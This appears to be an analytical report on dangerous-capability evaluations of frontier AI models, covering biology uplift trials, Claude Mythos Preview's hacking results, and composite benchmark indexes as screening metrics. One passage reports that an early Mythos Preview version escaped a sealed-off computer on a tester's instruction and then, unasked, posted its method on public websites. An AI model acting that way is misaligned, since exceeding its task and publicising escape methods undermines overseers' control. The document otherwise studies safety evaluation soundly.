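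All three Claude models Anthropic compared in May 2025 beat the virologists on VCT. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, but Sonnet 4 scored lower than Sonnet 3.7, despite beating it on the long virology tasks and on three of four sets of laboratory questions. Anthropic considered VCT saturated, meaning it could no longer help rule out danger.

Scores have continued to rise. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, lists 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions and tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third among 13 models. More capable models generally do better, but these results don't measure a correlation, and part of the pattern may only reflect release dates. A newer model can also score lower on one biology test while improving on others, as Sonnet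 4 did compared with Sonnet 3.7.

### What a high or low score means

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI companies after the release of Opus 4. They argue that a low score is reassuring because a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help anyone do it. A high score is ambiguous because the model may be able to guide an amateur, or it may only be good at the kind of question in the test.

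Some test questions differ a lot from the problems an attacker would face. One common test asks the model to find an error that its writers have put into a published laboratory protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg think VCT is more informative than this test or WMDP, because its writers tried to test practical knowledge that people can't find online. But they are still reluctant to infer from a multiple-choice test that a model would help someone in a laboratory.

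A screening metric with this asymmetry would be useful as long as some new models still scored low, because developers could clear those models with little effort. By mid-2025, leading models scored high on nearly all the public biology tests. These tests made up about 40% of the biology evaluations that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Sceptics also argue that the tests leave out the main obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that the tests largely ignore both, but doubt that hands-on skill matters more than other obstacles. They conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in applying the safeguards, because the evidence neither showed nor ruled out that Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon.

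### Trials with novices

A more direct way to measure the danger is to compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Few companies had done this by the time of the two decisions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although Meta had run a text-based one for Llama 3. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), two earlier trials found no significant benefit from AI, one in 2024 with 15 small teams and one that Anthropic ran with 30 experts and Claude 3.

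Two larger trials of mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.

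The other was the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The table shows some results from both, together with Anthropic's planning trial.

| Task | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering VCT questions | 10 | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Writing a weapons plan (Opus 4) | 8 to 10 per group | 25% | 63% |
| Keeping human cells alive in a laboratory | 153 | 55.3% | 68.8% |
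| Completing the core laboratory sequence | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI made a large difference on the written tasks but a small or uncertain one in the laboratory work. On VCT, novices with AI beat the experts, who scored 22.2%. But the written results come from very few people, and the ten who took VCT each answered some questions with AI and others without it.

The models in the laboratory trial included Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their VCT scores. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, compared with 12% of the internet-only group, but the expected benefit did not appear.

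The novices with AI did get further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more novices with AI than without it completed the step, and those who succeeded at the cell task finished about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Because completion rates were low, the main comparison had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

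Lack of hands-on skill is not the only explanation for the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task was to join pieces of DNA, and choosing the right pieces needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the laboratory work itself may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

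The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial with newer models might therefore show a larger benefit, although better advice on one step would not remove the difficulties in the others.

Experts also disagree about how long novices need to learn the practical skills. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and others at SecureBio argue that people can learn basic techniques within weeks, but that the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The cell task supports their view, since more than half of the novices without AI completed it, far more than the study's researchers had expected. However, only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence in eight weeks, which does not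 support it.

Newer models have also improved at written planning. In a later virology trial by Anthropic, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. No laboratory trial has yet shown how much of that improvement would carry over to physical work.

A metric that is easy to collect could therefore predict biology test scores very well and still predict harm poorly. Suppose, for illustration, that VCT scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. A metric that predicted VCT scores perfectly would then also have a correlation of 0.3 with laboratory help. If the metric's correlation with VCT scores were 0.9, its correlation with laboratory help could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The 2025 trial can't supply the real correlation between VCT scores and laboratory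 help because participants could switch between models, so the results don't show which models helped most.

Estimating it would take laboratory trials that assign people to particular models. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every release. Hong and colleagues started their trial in late June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so six-monthly studies that took as long would have to overlap.

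## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability in 2026

Hacking tests, unlike laboratory trials in biology, run entirely on computers, so testers can measure a new model's hacking ability within days. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not offer the model to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier.

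### What the hacking tests found

A hacker needs to find a vulnerability, a flaw in a program, and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner didn't allow. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), AISI and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

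| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 35 of the 40 tasks | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym, reproducing 1,507 known vulnerabilities | 67% | 83% |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| The Last Ones, complete takeovers | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Firefox 147, full or partial exploits | 15.2% | 84% |
| ExploitGym, working exploits | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
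| ExploitBench, flaws exploited for full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

In the Firefox test, the model receives a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into an exploit. Some of the browser's normal defences are missing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes in 250 attempts by Mythos Preview, a combined rate of 84%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results. It probably also includes partial successes, because Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred earlier attempts. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two.

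Cybench could not show the jump because Opus 4.6 had already reached the maximum score. CyberGym may be close to its limit too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which halves the gap between it and Mythos Preview. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which clearly separate the two models, appeared only after Mythos Preview was announced, so Anthropic had relied mainly on asking the model to attack real software.

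On the harder hacking tests, the April version of Mythos Preview scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people argued that the two models were equally good at hacking, and so that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that these people were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or using easy tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. In curl, a code library that people had already searched with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

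### Why Anthropic restricted the release

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask it for an exploit in the evening and have a working one by morning. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unfixed. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before other models caught up. Cheng and colleagues expected similar models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

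Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require this restriction. Under the policy, it assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, and rated catastrophic risk as low in each area. A screening metric used only to decide when to test for those risks could have worked perfectly and still missed the hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model from the public.

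### What the cheap metrics showed beforehand

Mythos Preview had no public Arena rating. To get one before launch, Anthropic would have had to promise Arena that it would release the same model, and it could not promise that before it knew whether release was safe. Anthropic could still have tested the model anonymously on the site, but strangers would have been able to use it.

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February, six weeks before launch, so even a rating on launch day would have come too late to inform that decision. In the following weeks, a tester told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them.

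Anthropic could have run a private preference test before that. It already pays people to choose between model answers as part of training, and a few thousand comparisons with Opus 4.6 would have been enough for a usable rating. The table of contents of the 2026 system card lists no such comparison, though it does list a section of staff impressions, with examples of striking or amusing answers. The closest thing to a helpfulness score was an informal poll in which staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Without the same estimate for Opus 4.6, the poll can't show how much more helpful the new model was.

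Signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable did serve as an early warning. Because of them, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking the model before wide internal use, which it had never done before. The company checked whether the model might damage its systems, not how well it could hack.

Anthropic also calculated a general capability score called the AECI, its own version of an Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. Until then, its best models had gained about 15.7 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads Anthropic's chart as showing about 153 points for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old pace, a gain of eight points would take

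8 / 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years

or about six months. The "over eight months" in the title comes from a different calculation. Anthropic fitted its trend in three ways, and in the steepest version progress had become 4.28 times faster, so two months would bring about 8.6 months of normal progress. In the gentlest version it had become only 1.86 times faster.

Anthropic warns that the margin of error is large because few of its benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was back on the old trend. Still, the AECI, which Anthropic calculates without public votes, showed something unusual.

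### How the general step compares with the hacking step

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

If Opus 4.6 was on the AECI trend for general capability, and Mythos Preview came two months later with 6 to 8.6 months of progress, then Mythos Preview was about 4 to 6.6 months ahead of the trend. That is slightly less than the estimate for hacking and well inside its interval. The comparison is rough because the AECI trend covers only Anthropic's models, while Epoch AI's trend includes other companies' models. If the AECI contains many hacking tests, the two scores would also agree partly because both measure hacking.

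Other general results also showed broad improvement. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), Mythos Preview beat the best competing model on 17 of 18 benchmark results, with a median lead of 13.1 points on those 17. The competing models came from other companies, so this doesn't measure the gain over Opus 4.6.

The individual hacking results look like much more than a few months of extra progress. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.4-fold on CyberGym, 12-fold on ExploitGym and 29-fold on the Firefox test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they rose only 1.4-fold.

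A steep S-curve could produce such differences from the same gain in general ability, because an exploit fails unless every part of it works. If the 29-fold rise on the Firefox test came entirely from eight AECI points, each point multiplied the odds by about 1.5. At that rate, if the general score were off by up to three points in either direction, a model predicted to succeed 50% of the time could actually succeed anywhere from 22% to 78% of the time. Evaluators could tell from the general score that a big change was coming, but they would still need the hacking test.

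### The UK measurements across models

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of different companies' models since before any of these tests existed. It estimates a time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

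AISI can't say exactly how far above. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens a task. With no limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

For comparison, AISI calculated from METR's data that, excluding Mythos Preview, the time horizon for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AI models were therefore improving at hacking and ordinary software work at nearly the same rate before April.

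Hacking ability also improved between versions of Mythos Preview. When AISI later tested a newer version, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, some of this could be luck, but the newer version was also far ahead in Epoch AI's wider set of tests. A developer that screened each model only once could miss such a gain.

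AISI's results for open models suggest that long attacks require more than hacking skill. On short hacking tasks, AISI found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished with a result similar to that of the older Opus 4.5. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

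### OpenAI's coding models

OpenAI's Codex models are a natural place to check whether coding training can raise hacking ability without making a model more pleasant to talk to. OpenAI tunes them for long programming tasks and says they are "not intended for conversational use". *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) describes three sharp jumps in performance on OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, all of which came with Codex models.

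OpenAI also tests models on simulated attacks against whole networks and counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The figures below come from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2-Codex and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Model | Kind | Passed out of 11 shared scenarios | Passed out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Coding | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | General | 7 | Four scenarios not run |
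| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 10 | 12 |

GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 with extra tuning for coding, so comparing it with GPT-5.2 Thinking nearly isolates the effect of that tuning. The two models had the same results on ten of the eleven scenarios. Only GPT-5.2-Codex passed the other one, by a route the scenario's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI credits part of GPT-5.2-Codex's record score on the hacking challenges to its ability to keep working after its context window (the text it can consider at once) fills up. This ability helps greatly in a long attack but hardly at all in a short chat.

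GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, is the stronger case. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from its predecessor's eight, and became the first model that OpenAI treated as high-capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category but could not rule it out. The gain was concentrated in long attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking challenges, and about the same in biology and on programming tasks from OpenAI's own code.

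Results from Irregular, an outside tester, don't follow this pattern. Its *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning, and the model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios. On the shorter network attacks, the general model GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular didn't give every model the same agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

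The Codex models therefore support only half of the idea. Specialised training probably contributed to the rise in GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking scores, although OpenAI also says the model combined coding skill with GPT-5.2's broader reasoning and knowledge. OpenAI's capability results include no preference test, so they don't show whether the model's chat rating changed.

Claude Fable 5 may turn out to be a better example. Arena's 2026 list rates it one point above Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, and the related Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking ability of any models it had released. If Fable 5 was already close to Fable 5.1 in hacking ability, then that ability rose sharply between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, even though voters rated the two almost equally. Confirming this would require hacking scores for Fable 5, and those scores still wouldn't show whether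 coding training caused the rise.

### General ability or specialised training

One explanation for the 2026 results is that hacking ability rises steeply with general ability. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its skills followed from general improvements "in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The gains in general and hacking ability were similar in size, which fits this explanation. The results for Opus 4.6, a general model, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day, also fit. AISI ranked both among the best on short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 got further in The Last Ones.

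The other explanation is that hacking depends on coding and agent training, whose effects chat ratings barely measure. GPT-5.3-Codex improved at long attacks while its biology scores stayed the same. Mythos Preview was more capable in biology than earlier Claude models, but Anthropic judged that the overall risk in biology had hardly changed. Carlini and colleagues' account also fits this explanation, because coding and agent training improves code and autonomy.

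The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Recent general capability scores include many coding and agent tasks, so a model that improves at those tasks will get a higher general score and also get better at hacking. Under either explanation, a general score could give a developer some warning, while chat ratings would be a weaker guide because voters rarely see a model attempt a long task.

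A developer could separate the explanations by giving a copy of a model extra coding and agent training, then measuring the original and the copy on general ability, chat preference and hacking with the same tools and token limits. If hacking rose only when general ability rose, that would support the first explanation. OpenAI's comparison of the two GPT-5.2 models was close to this experiment but much too small. OpenAI would need about 400 scenarios for each model to reliably detect a real difference between 7 and 8 passes in 11, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

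Researchers could also compare successive releases from several companies by fitting

hacking gain = a·(general gain) + b·(coding and agent gain) + c·(chat rating gain)

where the general score leaves out coding, agent and hacking tests. The first explanation predicts a large a and a b near zero, while the second predicts a large b. If c is near zero, chat ratings add nothing to what the other two scores already show. The missing figures are mostly the chat ratings. Anthropic could supply one of them by having its staff or partners compare answers from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 without knowing which was which.

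## A combined benchmark score as the cheap metric: the Epoch index and autonomous work

Anthropic's AECI, the general score that showed Claude Mythos Preview to be unusually capable, is a version of the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the ECI from benchmark results rather than votes. If the ECI predicts dangerous capabilities better than chat ratings do, developers could use it for screening instead. The most direct evidence is Epoch AI's comparison of the ECI with METR's time horizons, which measure autonomous work.

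### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a steep benchmark, scores climb from near zero to near perfect over a small range of capability.

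For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 and scores of 78% on a mathematics contest test and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. If both tests have a steepness of 0.2, the formula gives the contest test a difficulty of 135.6 and FrontierMath a difficulty of 149.2. A model five points more capable, at 147, would score 91% on the contest test and 39% on FrontierMath.

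Nobody knows C, D or a beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Ren and colleagues' principal component analysis needed every model's score on every benchmark, but the ECI can compare two models that share no tests, as long as other models link the tests they took.

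The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### What the index costs

The calculation usually takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues call the method "incredibly cheap" because it uses existing benchmark results and needs no user votes or new evaluations. A developer with an unreleased model doesn't have those results and would have to run at least four benchmarks, the minimum Epoch AI requires. But developers run benchmarks on new models anyway, and they can do so privately, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

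Measuring a time horizon takes longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs, six for each task, followed by checks for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. When it updated its list in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

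The index has some of the weaknesses of ratings. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces the second problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards. A developer that wanted to avoid the expensive tests could also deliberately lower its model's scores, and independent benchmark runs would be harder to arrange before a release.

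### How well it predicts time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and tested the line on the rest. The R², or squared correlation, was 0.85. They repeated the analysis with single benchmarks in place of the index. A later analysis by Epoch AI, which Mordi reported for the news site Aigazine, gave a higher figure for the index.

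| Predictor of the time horizon | R² | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability index, Ho and colleagues | 0.85 | Models left out of the fit |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) alone | 0.75 | Same method |
| FrontierMath alone | 0.97 | Same method, about ten models in all |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 | Same method |
| ECI, late 2025 | 0.92 | Mordi mentions no held-out models |

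The 0.75 is therefore for a science exam, not the index. The 0.92 may only measure how well a line fits the models it was fitted to, so 0.85 is the safer figure. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted the held-out horizons worse than guessing their average would, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software. With so few models in common, some of these results are probably due to chance.

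The fitted line converts capability into minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

Here C is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and about three hours for GPT-5. METR's quick estimate for an early GPT-4.5 was about 30 minutes, and its figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were four points apart on the October 2025 Arena list, too close for chat ratings to separate them. Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 an ECI of 137, o3 147 and GPT-5 150. It also puts GPT-4.5 about five points below o1 and four below o3-mini, which matches most of OpenAI's danger tests but not the Arena votes.

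The index is less reliable for the small gains of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.4 points above Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o scored 1.7 above GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly below GPT-4 Turbo. These three differences are in the same order as the differences on Cybench and RE-Bench, unlike the Arena differences. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained another 4.1 points, the largest gain of the four, with only a modest improvement in hacking and AI research. The margins of error are also larger than any of these gains. For example, Claude 3 Opus's score could be anywhere from 118 to 131.

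### Why one number predicts so much

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects. A model's score on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its mathematics score almost as well as it predicts its score on another coding benchmark.

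Epoch AI warns that wide date ranges inflate such correlations, and gives METR's time horizons as an example. These cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. A shared trend over time like this can make otherwise unrelated scores correlate at 0.8.

The R² of 0.85 has the same problem. It would fall to 0.39 among models whose index values were a third as spread out, if the scatter around the line stayed the same. A developer comparing a new model with its previous one is also working with a narrow range of index values.

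In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed complete results on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard (some were the same model with different reasoning settings). Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu then removed from every benchmark the part that rose with release date and repeated the analysis. The general factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Models of similar age therefore differ in general ability, so the index can contain information that their release dates don't.

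### Three predictions from late 2025

In December 2025 Epoch AI used the index to predict the time horizons of three new models. Mordi reports the predictions, which fit Epoch AI's table of index values. From Opus 4.5 to Gemini 3 Pro, the index rises by 4.1 points and the predicted horizon nearly doubles, a rate of 4.4 points per doubling. When Epoch AI launched the index, its rule of thumb was about five points per doubling.

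| Model | ECI, with margin of error | Predicted horizon | METR's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6) | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |

Every prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value, which is respectable on a scale that runs from seconds to many hours. But the predicted order was wrong, since Gemini 3 Pro had the highest prediction and the lowest measurement. Mordi presented it as the model that lasts longest on complicated tasks, but METR did not publish its results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 until February 2026.

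Suppose a developer had to run further autonomy tests on any model with a time horizon above four hours. If it had relied on the predictions, it would have wrongly tested Gemini 3 Pro, whose actual horizon was shorter than that, and wrongly skipped GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, whose actual horizons were longer.

Uncertainty in the scores could explain much of this. The margins on the three index values overlap, so the ECI didn't clearly rank the models. METR first measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure that one of the researchers behind the method discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the measurement's 95% interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes the predicted 2.6 hours.

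Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have almost identical index values, at 149.9 and 150.0, but METR's time horizon for Opus 4.5 is about twice as long as GPT-5's. If we add GPT-5 to the three models in the table, the rank correlation between index and time horizon is exactly zero. Four models are far too few to show that the link has disappeared, but the 0.92 correlation does not appear among these leading models, which were released within a few months of each other.

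### What is left after general ability

The predictions were too high for a Google model and too low for an Anthropic one. Ho and colleagues had already found this pattern in older models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google more for image tasks.

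METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so models from a company that concentrates on code should have longer horizons than the index predicts. A developer could allow for this by adding a separate coding score or a correction for each company. That might not help much, given how badly SWE-bench Verified did on its own.

Zhu tested a similar idea on four benchmarks of professional and agent work. Three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one factor did. The gain was small, with squared error falling by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. The four benchmarks also did not form a separate factor, so Zhu found no distinct ability for agent work that the other tests missed.

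Harder tests may reveal more differences between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked a growing set of benchmarks and found that the number of components needed to capture 99% of the variation in scores rose from three to five. One general factor dominated within each period, but new kinds of model differed in ways that only new benchmarks could detect. An index built from older benchmarks could therefore miss a new skill when it first appears.

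Even within software, a single number doesn't show which tasks a model can do reliably. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still be reliable at a particular dangerous task that takes a person three hours.

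### A separate index for hacking

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 hacking benchmarks and recalculates each model's capability from its hacking results alone. On this score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend.

The general ECI excludes hacking tests, which makes it a fairer predictor of hacking ability, because any agreement with the Cyber ECI can't come simply from counting the same results twice. But Epoch AI scales both scores to grow at the same overall pace, so comparing their long-term trends wouldn't show whether one predicts the other. Researchers would have to check whether models that score unusually high on one also score unusually high on the other.

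They can't yet do this for the most important case. Epoch AI says the early version of Mythos Preview, for example, has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, which requires results on at least four general benchmarks. The Cyber ECI can't replace the expensive tests either, because it is calculated from their results. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's simulated networks.

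### When the hard tasks run out

METR's measurements reached the limit of its tasks in 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That result is consistent with a prediction of either 20 or 60 hours.

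The index becomes less precise in the same way. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 index points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5, or about three months of progress at the current pace. A few faulty questions can make that much difference. At the other extreme, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest very hard benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet.

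*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how wide the uncertainty can become. It estimates a different horizon, for answers the model gives without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The central estimate was 7.2 hours, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

Epoch AI can keep the index useful by adding harder benchmarks, and the index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch's overview of the ECI. METR has added harder tasks too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Before METR's update, its chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI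 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At 14 index points a year, each doubling corresponds to 4.7 points, close to the 4.4 used in the predictions of 2025.

Any two measures that rise steadily will seem to have a stable relation, as these two do. A better test would compare the index with horizons on METR's new tasks among models released at about the same time, as the three predictions of 2025 did.

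The horizons also depend on how METR times people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This would not change the order of the models, but it would matter a great deal to a rule that required stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached a fixed number of hours.

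It is harder to say what a long time horizon means for real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, all at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The best model at the start of September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes.

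Part of this gap comes from the 80% standard. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. The estimate of 26.7 hours also lies outside the range that METR's older tasks could measure. Still, METR says its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

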